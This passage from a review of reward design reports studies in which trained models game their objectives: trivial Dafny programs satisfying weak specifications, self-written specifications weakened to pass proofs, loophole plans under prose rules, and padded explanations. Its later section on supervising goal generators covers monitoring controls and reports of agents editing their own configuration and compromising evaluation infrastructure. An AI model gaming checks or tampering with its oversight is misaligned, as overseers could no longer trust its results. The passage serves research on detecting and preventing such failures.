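Extra training doesn't explain the improvement, since an agent without shaping reached only 4.7% on DoorKey-8×8 even with as many attempts as the trials and full training combined. Much of the gain came from the fixed list, which includes an instruction not to add rewards at every step. It accounted for 19 of the 29 points between revision with results only and the full method on DoorKey-8×8, and 59 of the 75 on KeyCorridor. The warnings may have added something, but with ten runs per condition the remaining differences could be chance. Results were especially erratic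 on KeyCorridor, where eight of the ten runs with the full method ended at or near 100%, one at 50% and one at 19%.

An owner can therefore get much of the benefit by adding a short list of known faults to the prompt. The warnings need more care because they can be wrong. In a smaller test with three runs per condition, removing the reward-hacking warning raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, which suggests the warning had led the model to change rewards that were working.

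The warning failed completely on two locomotion tasks, where a simulated body has to run or hop forward. These tasks have no point at which the agent succeeds, so the recorded success rate was always zero, even when the average reward was around 2,000. The warning therefore appeared after every trial, and the model responded by removing useful terms from the reward. The researchers replaced it with a warning that compared the two halves of each trial and appeared if the reward fell by more than 10% or changed by less than 5%. This ended the false alarms but didn't clearly improve the agents. The hopping agents had needed more training rather than a better reward. Those with revised rewards averaged 472, while those with the ordinary reward averaged 882 after 1,600 training attempts instead of 1,000.

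A success check that rejects everything, like many of those in VerifierBench, would cause the same false alarm in the playroom. A robot that tidied perfectly would get a reward of 3 but a success rate of 0%, and the warning would prompt the model to change a reward that didn't need fixing.

### High scores for behaviour that people reject

Success rates are harder to trust for robots than in a grid world, where reaching the goal square leaves little to interpret. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program and at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, presents BIRD, a common framework for systems that write a reward, train a policy on it and revise the reward. The researchers used BIRD to compare six published methods, including Eureka, on 21 simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and within each set of tasks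 every method used the same learning algorithm. Each search trained 40 policies, eight in each of five rounds, except for one method that trains only one policy per round.

Under these conditions, the methods performed much alike. One called REvolve, which keeps several groups of reward programs and recombines them, did best on three of the four sets of tasks, but none of the others consistently beat the rest. The researchers also tested 30 design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

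- keeping the version of a policy that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the last version
- summarising the feedback for the model
- ranking rewards by task success
- showing the model its last four exchanges.

Most of the reward programs were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights. Adding more rounds therefore brought smaller and smaller gains.

The researchers then checked whether a high score meant that the robot had done what a person would want. Two of them rated 257 video clips for completion (whether the robot did the task) and naturalness (whether it did so in the way they expected). The table gives the rank correlation between their completion ratings and the benchmark's scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

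| Benchmark | Typical tasks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | A robot arm pushes objects and opens drawers | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | Simple bodies run, hop or reach | 0.57 |
| Assistax | A robot feeds a person or scratches an itch | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | A humanoid walks or crawls | 0.26 |

These figures are rough because there were only two raters, both of whom co-wrote the study. The low figure for HumanoidBench also covers just two tasks, and the raters gave nearly every clip a low mark, which limits how strongly the ratings could track any score. The clips themselves are still persuasive. Nine of the 67 trained humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two policies that the researchers wrote by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, earned about as much, so this was not just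 an accident of training.

An owner who only wants the robot to cross a room may not mind how it moves, but a policy for scratching an itch had a more serious fault. It also scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. The reward includes terms for contact force, so a reviewer who read only its list of variables might have felt reassured. A separate Assistax reward, based on human preferences, gave the policy a low score.

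Video might not have revealed the problem, because force is hard to see. Records of behaviour should therefore include physical quantities such as forces and speeds, even when the goal does not mention them. In the playroom, a log of impacts might show that a robot puts the balls away by hurling them past the lamp.

### Weak specifications in a formal language

Stating the goal in a formal language and proving that the result meets it might avoid such failures. Dafny, a programming language built for this purpose, lets a programmer state what a function requires of its inputs and what must be true of its output. A verifier then tries to prove that the code meets this specification for every allowed input, instead of testing only some of them.

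In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to write Dafny code for given specifications. A program earned 1 if the verifier proved it correct and 0.1 if it only compiled. Changing the specification or turning off the verifier earned nothing. The average reward on unseen tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

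Some of this reward came from specifications that did not define the task. One task, about packing cowbells into boxes, had a specification that required only this of the answer:

```
ensures result >= 0
```

The model's program always returned 0, and the verifier proved that 0 is not negative. An equivalent playroom goal would require at least zero balls in the bin.

In another task, the specification contained a function that calculated the area of a farm, and the model's program just called that function. Tan counts both cases as exploiting the specification, but only the first program gives an owner wrong answers. The farm program gives the right answer, although it shows little about the model's ability to write programs.

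Tan found these cases by reading the model's answers to five tasks, so they don't show how much of the reward came from weak specifications. A language model then rated all 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger collection, and Tan kept the 1,149 that it judged faithful enough to their descriptions, not too revealing and not trivial. In a new training run on these tasks, the average reward on unseen tasks reached only 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end. The tasks Tan kept were also harder, so the lower reward doesn't measure the cheating either.

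The problem is worse when the model writes the specification, since it can then make its own task easier. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) gave models finished programs and trained them to write specifications that the verifier could prove. When the only reward was for successful proofs, the proof rate rose but the specifications got weaker, because the model left out anything difficult to prove. *Re:Form* then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. The verifier checked that the new specification allowed every input the reference allowed and promised at least as much about the output. This stopped the decline in quality but slightly lowered the proof rate.

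*SpecRL* describes a repair that uses examples of wrong results. The system runs a finished program on some inputs, changes the outputs and rewards a specification for rejecting the altered input-output pairs. For example, a program that finds the largest number in a list returns 5 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and the altered outputs are 14, 100 and 3. For an empty list it returns −1, and the altered output is 99. A specification that covers only non-empty lists and requires only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list rejects one of these four wrong outputs. If it also requires the result to come from the list, it rejects three. To reject the fourth, it has to define the result for an empty list.

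Both repairs need a trusted specification or a working program to compare with. The owner of a new goal usually has neither, but can supply examples of unacceptable results, such as two balls in the bin and one on the floor, and require the goal to reject them.

### Rules and rubrics in prose

Goals written in prose are no safer than goals written as code. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained a language model to do well under simulated institutional rules. Their benchmark has 72 rule systems, all written in ordinary language. Thirty-two are real regulations restored to the form they had before regulators closed known loopholes, 20 are invented systems with planted loopholes, and the other 20 move those invented systems into fictional worlds.

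The model received the rules and a rubric for scoring outcomes, and wrote a plan. A second language model identified the actions in the plan, simulated their effects and applied the rubric. The model was not asked to find loopholes, but after training, its plans covered 61.25% of the changes that regulators had made to close loopholes in the real regulations. Of the strategies it found, 90.85% matched one of those changes. Another language model did the matching, and it agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled pairs.

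In one case, a traveller earned a point for every dollar saved on a flight and 50 points for arriving. The model recommended booking a cheaper ticket to a more distant city, with a stopover at the traveller's real destination, and leaving the plane there. It also advised taking only hand luggage, since checked bags would travel on to the final city, and not linking the booking to a frequent flyer account, which the airline could suspend. The plan gets around the airline's pricing rules.

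Training was not the only cause of these results. The same number of plans sampled from the untrained model covered 53.75% of the regulators' changes. The loopholes are public knowledge, so the model may have learned about them before the experiment. In the fictional worlds, the untrained model did better than the trained one (60.60% against 52.10%). The study is therefore stronger evidence that prose rules allow such plans than that training makes a model find them. The plans ran only in a simulation, so they might not work in practice.

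The attempts to repair the rules are relevant to anyone who states a goal in prose. After each successful exploit, the system added a sentence to forbid it. When the researchers continued this for 100 rounds on five of the real regulations, the model kept finding new loopholes. In the rules on drug patents and credit cards, some later plans used the same underlying trick as earlier ones but complied with the wording of the new prohibitions. Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but hardly changed the total number the model found.

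### Code and prose under equal optimisation

None of the studies cited here trains agents equally hard on one goal written both ways and then measures how often they exploit each version, though three come close.

One example is Parac and Ardon's comparison, described earlier, between a reward machine and a model that judged the whole written command. However, the reward machine also gave rewards more often.

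The BIRD paper introduces two methods that differ only in how they choose between candidate rewards. In one, a vision-language model acts as a judge, reading the task description and rating how fully the robot completed the task from video frames. The other uses the benchmark's own reward code or, on Meta-World, its success check. With the same number of trained policies, the code version ranked first among the eight methods tested and the judge version ranked second. But the ranking was based on the benchmark's scores, and on Meta-World the code version used those same scores to choose its rewards. Both versions also trained every policy on code, so the comparison is about how to choose a reward, not about training on prose.

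Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, kept training equal and could measure the true result exactly. Their tasks use small programs that allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role. A language model must explain each decision by citing the features that caused it. Each program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers could compute which features actually caused each decision and score every explanation from 0 to 1.

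The same model was trained for 150 steps with several verifiers. Its true score on programs outside its training set started at 0.731.

| Verifier that supplied the reward | Its own score at the end | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | Same as true | 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs |
| Code that checks only whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
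| Code that checks only whether relevant features are cited | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Code that checks only the decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |

Neither of the middle two checks penalises irrelevant features, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one example it cited eight features when only three mattered. The last check failed because almost every response named the right decision and got full reward, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the model nothing to learn from. An owner would notice this in the training record as a long series of identical rewards.

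A verifier that used a language model did no such harm, and training with it gave about the same results as training with the exact checker. The model only identified which features an explanation cited, and the exact formula determined the rest of the score, so the experiments did not test a goal written in prose. They do show that a somewhat unreliable language model combined with the right formula can be a better source of reward than code that applies the wrong formula perfectly. The experiments used small language models and one kind of task, and the amount of harm varied widely between repetitions.

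Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues could largely predict which verifiers would cause problems. They gave each verifier pairs of explanations and counted how often it ranked the worse one higher. The verifier that checked for sufficient features did this 20.8% of the time, and the one that checked only the decision did no better than chance. An owner could use the same test to compare a goal program with a model judge on recorded attempts.

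### Repairing the goal after a failure

People usually argue for readable code on the grounds that someone can find and change the faulty term after a failure. Wang and colleagues print one such repair in full. Their model's first draft of the reward code for DoorKey-8×8 gave +0.2 for picking up the key, +0.25 for opening the door and +0.01 for every step the agent held the key while the door was closed. With a discount factor of 0.99, holding the key for ever without opening the door was worth 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 1, about as much as reaching the goal.

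The agent succeeded in 29% of the trial attempts. That rate could not have triggered any of the automatic warnings, but the model still removed the holding bonus. Success rose to 67% in the next trial and 78% in the one after, and the final version reached 99% after full training. This is consistent with the fixed-list result, since a model that looks for rewards given at every step can find one in a few lines of code.

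In the printed final program, the new code that tracks how far the agent has moved through each room only updates two variables that never affect the reward, although the researchers credit this code with part of the improvement. The changes from the first draft that do affect the reward are the removal of the holding bonus, a larger reward for opening the door and a different penalty for wasting time. Anyone can check this because the goal is written as code, but a plausible comment can evidently mislead even people who know the program well. A data-flow analysis would have flagged both variables.

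Wider comparisons give less support to the idea that finding the fault is what matters. Wang and colleagues compared repairing a reward with generating three independent drafts and keeping the best. Keeping the best draft reached 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8, compared with 97.6% for repair, and 60.1% on KeyCorridor, compared with 86.7%. The two methods tied on a third task. With ten runs each, none of these differences is statistically clear.

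The BIRD experiments found four choices that clearly helped, and telling the model how each reward term had behaved, as Eureka does, was not one of them. Revision also did not bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's own. Across four methods and ten Meta-World tasks, the distance fell significantly over five rounds in one of the 40 combinations and grew in ten. A different reward can train an equally good policy, so this isn't necessarily a failure, but it suggests that these systems were not gradually correcting errors in a goal.

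Revising rewards over several rounds did help on some hard tasks. When Eureka had a budget of 16 rewards for each Meta-World task, it did equally well on seven of the ten tasks whether the model wrote all the rewards at once or revised them in stages. On the other three, writing them all at once gave the worst results. The best evidence for targeted repair is still that InterEvolve succeeded less often when the model had to rewrite whole programs.

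All these experiments tested language models whose task was to raise a score. None tested whether a person can find a fault in a reward after seeing an agent exploit it. This should be easier than finding the fault beforehand, because the recording shows what to look for. For example, an owner who has watched the robot dip one ball into the bin 18 times knows to read the rule about balls entering the bin.

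A fault may also be something missing from the code. No term in the repaired playroom program is responsible for the upturned bin, so the owner has to add a condition that the bin is upright. Because the goal is written as code, they can test the change in seconds, without any training, by running the new program on the saved recordings. The total for the attempt with the upturned bin drops from 3 to 0, while the seven earlier test attempts keep their totals.

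With a model judge, the owner could make the same change more easily by adding "and leave the bin upright" to the prose. To find out which verdicts the addition changed, they would have to run the judge several times on each recording, because some verdicts may differ between runs even when the prose stays the same.

In either case, the robot has learned the old goal, so it will keep turning the bin over until it trains on the new one. It may find another gap during that training.

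## Supervising an agent that keeps writing new goals

So far the playroom's owner has had one goal program and enough time to study it. Some agents, such as those in OMNI-EPIC, now practise on goals that a language model keeps inventing, usually before anyone has read them. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a single language model that proposes tasks, solves them and learns from both, without any tasks from people. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), agents trained on self-generated tasks and checks performed almost as well as agents trained on tasks that people had annotated. If the owner ran such a system overnight, it might produce 1,000 new goals when the owner has time to read only 50.

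### Creativity and control

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) discusses open-ended search, in which a system keeps producing new things instead of optimising towards a fixed target. The paper distinguishes the designer's ideal objective, which includes not causing harm, from what the algorithm rewards (explicit incentives) and what the resulting agents pursue (agent incentives). The explicit incentive is nearly always a direct translation of the ideal objective in ordinary training, but in open-ended search it is often only a guess about which conditions will lead to good results. The designer is therefore more like someone regulating an economy than someone designing a product.

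Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is biological evolution, which rewarded only survival and reproduction but produced human intelligence. People then came to value justice, creativity and much else that a ruthless pursuit of reproduction would have eliminated. They argue that nearly everything of moral worth came from this departure, so it may be desirable for agents to go beyond the incentives that produced them. They also give examples of how unpredictable such systems are. Breeders produced tame foxes in 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without solving the problem they were meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues make few confident recommendations and leave open whether the tension between creativity and control can be resolved.

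In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue for such systems. They call a system open-ended for a particular observer if its products are both novel and learnable. The products are novel if, were the observer to stop learning today, some later products would always be harder to predict. They are learnable if seeing more past products makes later ones easier to predict. In their view, an AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks must be open-ended, because it has to find solutions that no person has found. They doubt that anyone could efficiently collect a fixed dataset that teaches this.

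Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, a system is no longer open-ended for people once its products become too complex for them to learn from. They therefore consider human understanding necessary for usefulness as well as for safety. They admit that nobody knows how to direct an open-ended system effectively while keeping it open-ended. They also want such systems to alert people to unexpected and possibly important products, which would help an owner who can read only one goal in 20.

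Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept these potential benefits but argue that safety must come before deployment. They describe a trilemma among speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two makes the third worse. Their example is OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that users can extend with skills. Its public registry grew to more than 5,400 skills within 60 days, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. Safety fell behind growth in this case, but one case doesn't show that it always must. Some critics object that constraints on open-ended systems may not work, or may slow valuable research. Sheth and colleagues reply that they want early analysis of the risks, not broad limits on development.

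The two sides differ mainly about timing, since Hughes and colleagues want safety and open-endedness to advance together. Neither side says what the playroom's owner should read. Ecoffet and colleagues come closer to addressing this, noting that human input is expensive and asking which kinds have the most effect. One answer is for the owner to approve the parts that goals are made from, or the program that chooses the goals, instead of each goal.

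### Approving a vocabulary or a generator

*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) presents ATLAS, which generates both reward machines and the grid worlds where an agent practises them. Every goal uses a fixed vocabulary of 889 propositions, such as carrying a blue ball or facing a locked door. By default, a goal is a sequence of one to five propositions that the agent must make true in order, with a reward of 1 at the end. This allows up to 889 + 889² + … + 889⁵ goals, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴. A supervisor could not read them all, but could read the 889 propositions, many of which differ only in colour, and the code that decides when each is true.

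Most random pairs of goals and worlds are useless for training. The agent could solve only 2.7% of pairs in which the goal and world were drawn independently. A goal might require opening a red door in a world without doors, for example. ATLAS keeps a collection of pairs for which the agent's best result so far is well above what it currently expects to achieve. One version also creates new pairs by editing those in the collection. The solvable share of the collection rose to nearly 100% during training. This filter removes impossible goals but not harmful ones. A goal with a loophole is also solvable, and it will look ideal for training if the agent has exploited the loophole only once.

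In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the program that chooses the agent's goals. They first tried a simple version, CodeGoal, in Craftax-Classic, a game of survival and crafting. It did about as well as existing methods on important achievements but was slow to reach the hardest ones. In their full method, SGRL, the model designs a reusable Python function, writes it, then reviews and corrects it. The function receives a short text description of what the agent sees, what it carries and how hungry it is, and returns three goals in order of priority. The policy takes these goals as input. A second model lists the actions relevant to each goal, and the system discourages the agent from taking any others.

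Every 2 million steps, the language model updates the priority weights in the function. After 5 million steps, SGRL scored 33.8% on a measure that combines success rates for 22 achievements. The same learning algorithm without goals scored 24.8%, and the best rival method, which consulted a language model every 200 steps, scored 28.5%.

The table compares what a supervisor would have to approve in each system.

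| | ATLAS | SGRL |
|---|---|---|
| Approve once | The 889 propositions, the code that evaluates them and the rules for joining them | The function and the goals it can return |
| Approve again during training | Nothing, while the vocabulary and rules stay fixed | Each new set of weights, and the list of actions for each new goal |
| Possible faults after approval | A harmful combination of approved propositions | A bad choice of goal in a situation nobody foresaw |

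SGRL gives the supervisor less to read, but what remains is harder to judge, because new weights are just numbers that can greatly change what the agent pursues. In a version without priorities, the function made collecting a diamond a goal only after 9 million steps, whereas the agent using the full method had collected one by about 3.7 million.

The model is prompted to change only the weights, but it returns the whole program, so it could also change the logic. A tool could enforce the instruction by replacing every priority weight in the old and new programs with the same placeholder and rejecting the update if the two syntax trees then differ. ATLAS doesn't need this check because its generator can only rearrange approved parts, but that also means its goals can never refer to anything outside the 889 propositions. Neither study tested whether a person could supervise its system.

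### Harmful combinations of approved parts

Like a fixed vocabulary, a shared library lets a supervisor check part of every goal by checking the functions the goals share. If 1,000 playroom goals all call the same 20 functions, such as `in_bin`, each function deserves much more testing than any single goal.

Approving each part does not make every combination safe. Suppose the owner approves the predicates full(bin), at_doorway(bin) and off(lamp). None is worrying by itself, and the generator might then write

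F (full(bin) and at_doorway(bin) and off(lamp))

which rewards the robot for leaving a full bin in a dark doorway, where somebody could trip over it. Checking combinations by hand quickly becomes impractical. Twenty predicates form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and ATLAS's 889 propositions form 394,716 pairs. Hughes and colleagues and Sheth and colleagues give a similar warning about whole systems, whose parts may each be safe but interact badly.

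The vocabulary also leaves out much of what an agent does on the way to its goal. Some of the test problems that Furelos-Blanco and colleagues designed by hand require the agent to pick up keys and unlock doors that do not appear in the goal. In another, the agent has to face a square, but unlocking a certain door to reach one makes the task impossible to finish. A supervisor who read only the propositions would not expect these extra steps or the dead end.

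An owner can approve a short list of forbidden combinations as well as a list of parts. For reward machines, a tool can add a rule such as "never a full bin in the doorway with the lamp off" to each new goal and run the emptiness test described earlier. If no successful sequence remains, the goal requires the hazard, and the tool should reject it. If some sequences remain, the tool can keep the rule in the goal, so the robot gets no reward if it creates the hazard. This works only for combinations somebody thought to list, so the owner still has to read some complete goals.

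### How many goals to read

Suppose each of the 1,000 new goals independently has a 1% chance of being faulty, and the owner picks n of them at random. A reader who notices every fault finds at least one with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If the reader notices only half the faults, the probability is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

| Goals read | Reader notices every fault | Reader notices half the faults |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% | 22.2% |
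| 100 | 63.4% | 39.4% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 77.8% |
| 600 | 99.8% | 95.1% |

A reader who catches every fault therefore has about a 40% chance of finding one in 50 goals, and would need to read about 300 for a 95% chance. The second column may be more realistic, since people in the capture-the-flag experiment usually accepted rules that allowed a loss.

Even a 95% chance of finding at least one fault leaves most of the faults unfound. If ten of 1,000 goals are faulty, a perfect reader who reads 300 will find three of the ten on average, and the other seven will remain in the unread 700. A sample can help the owner decide whether to trust a batch, but it doesn't remove the faults in the goals nobody read. After finding even one fault, the owner should hold back the whole batch and search it for others of the same kind.

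Faults in generated goals are often related. One baseline in *Explorer-Zero* treats the most common final state among the agent's attempts as the correct outcome for a task. If most attempts make the same mistake, the wrong outcome is counted as correct, and the same error may well affect similar tasks.

An owner can use such patterns to choose which goals to read. Suppose all ten faulty goals use the predicate at_doorway, no other goal does, and the library has 20 predicates. A random sample of 50 goals would include a faulty one only about 40% of the time. If the owner instead reads one goal that uses each predicate, 20 goals are enough to include a faulty one.

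### When the generator drifts

The arithmetic also depends on a constant fault rate, but the goals usually change as the agent learns. In ATLAS, the collection began with simple problems and gradually filled with larger worlds and longer goals. The average number of edits used to produce each problem also rose, so later goals were further from anything a supervisor could have read at the start.

Systems that train language models on tasks the models generate have a similar feedback loop. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes one that turns failed searches into reusable skills. The new skills change how often the solver succeeds, which changes the rewards that train the task generator. R-Few, the system in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), shows its generator examples from people, so a small amount of human input influences many tasks. But it also selects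 tasks of medium difficulty for the current solver, so the tasks it selects will change as the solver improves.

Suppose 0.2% of the first 500 playroom goals are faulty and 1.8% of the next 500 are, so the average is still 1%. An owner who reads 50 of the first 500 and then lets the generator continue unsupervised has only a 9.5% chance of finding a fault, even if they recognize every fault they read. Reading 25 from each half raises the chance to about 40%, and reading all 50 from the second half raises it to 60%. A random sample of a finished batch remains valid despite the drift, but an early sample is weak evidence about goals written later.

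Sheth and colleagues state this problem formally. Let R_t(A) be the harm that an observer with the knowledge available at time t expects from a product A, and let ε be the most they will accept. Certification fails if there are later times t′ < t* for which

R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε but R_t(A_t*) > ε

so that an earlier product passes and a later one does not. For the playroom, this means that the owner has to keep sampling for as long as the generator runs, and should read more of the goals that least resemble those already approved.

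### Controls around the goal code

Several controls can reduce how much the owner has to read. Working systems already use some of them, but this doesn't show how much harm they prevent.

| Control | In the playroom | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed execution | Goal code runs without access to files or the network | Wang and colleagues ran generated rewards in a restricted environment |
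| A declared list of variables | The system rejects a goal that reads anything not on the list | InterEvolve's validator does this |
| A success check that stays fixed | The model that revises the reward cannot change the check | InterEvolve works this way |
| Versioned goals | Every reward record identifies the exact code that produced it | Yin and colleagues link each verdict to a version of the check, but for a benchmark rather than a stream of new goals |
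| Extra review of new variables and code | A person reads any goal that uses something unapproved | A proposal without a direct test |

Versioning works best if a tool computes an identifier from the text of each goal and of every function it calls. If someone later finds a fault in `in_bin`, the owner can list every goal that used the faulty version and every policy trained on those goals. The agent should not decide what goes into this record. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, built an agent that set its own goals in prose and wrote to its long-term memory only when it chose to. When users asked for different kinds of task, the agent adjusted in its next run, but it didn't save their feedback, so the change soon disappeared. It also sometimes failed to record finished tasks and then set itself the same ones again.

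The validator could send goals that use variables or functions outside its approved list to a person for extra review instead of rejecting them. If 960 of the 1,000 goals use only approved variables and functions, the owner can read the other 40 and use the remaining ten readings on a random sample of the 960. This rule would miss the goal that puts the bin in the dark doorway, because all its parts are approved. If training rewarded the generator for goals that pass without review, it could also learn to avoid review, so review results should not be part of its reward.

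All of this depends on the agent being unable to change the goal code. In a simulated playroom, the robot can only drive and grip, so it cannot change its goal program. An agent that works on a computer may be able to open the file. Nachkov and colleagues' agent had tools for writing files and ran in the directory that held its own source code and prompts, so it could have changed its instructions, although the researchers do not report that it did. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that set up a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. Its user noticed the changed behaviour only two weeks later.

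To prevent this, the owner can keep the goal code on a separate machine that receives a record of the agent's actions and returns only a score. The agent should have no password for that machine, and only a person should be able to install new versions of the code. Ordinary isolation may not be enough for capable agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI compromised parts of its research infrastructure. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports that they also tampered with OpenAI's cloud environment in activity aimed at its evaluation systems.

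Other ideas are still research proposals. Sheth and colleagues suggest tiered oversight, in which cheap monitors screen everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable or more expensive reviewers. They also suggest overseers that keep learning alongside the system they watch, and complexity budgets, which limit how much each new product may differ from the last. In the playroom, a budget might allow each new goal to add only one predicate to an approved goal. This would slow the drift and make each change easier to read, but many small steps could still lead to a goal the owner would never have approved.

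Ecoffet and colleagues propose an experiment that could show how far early review can be trusted. Researchers would run an open-ended system for a while, copy it several times, and let each copy continue with different random choices. An owner could copy the agent after its first 500 playroom goals, let ten copies each write 500 more, and read a sample from every copy. If the copies produced very different goals or fault rates, approval of the first 500 would be a poor guide to later goals.
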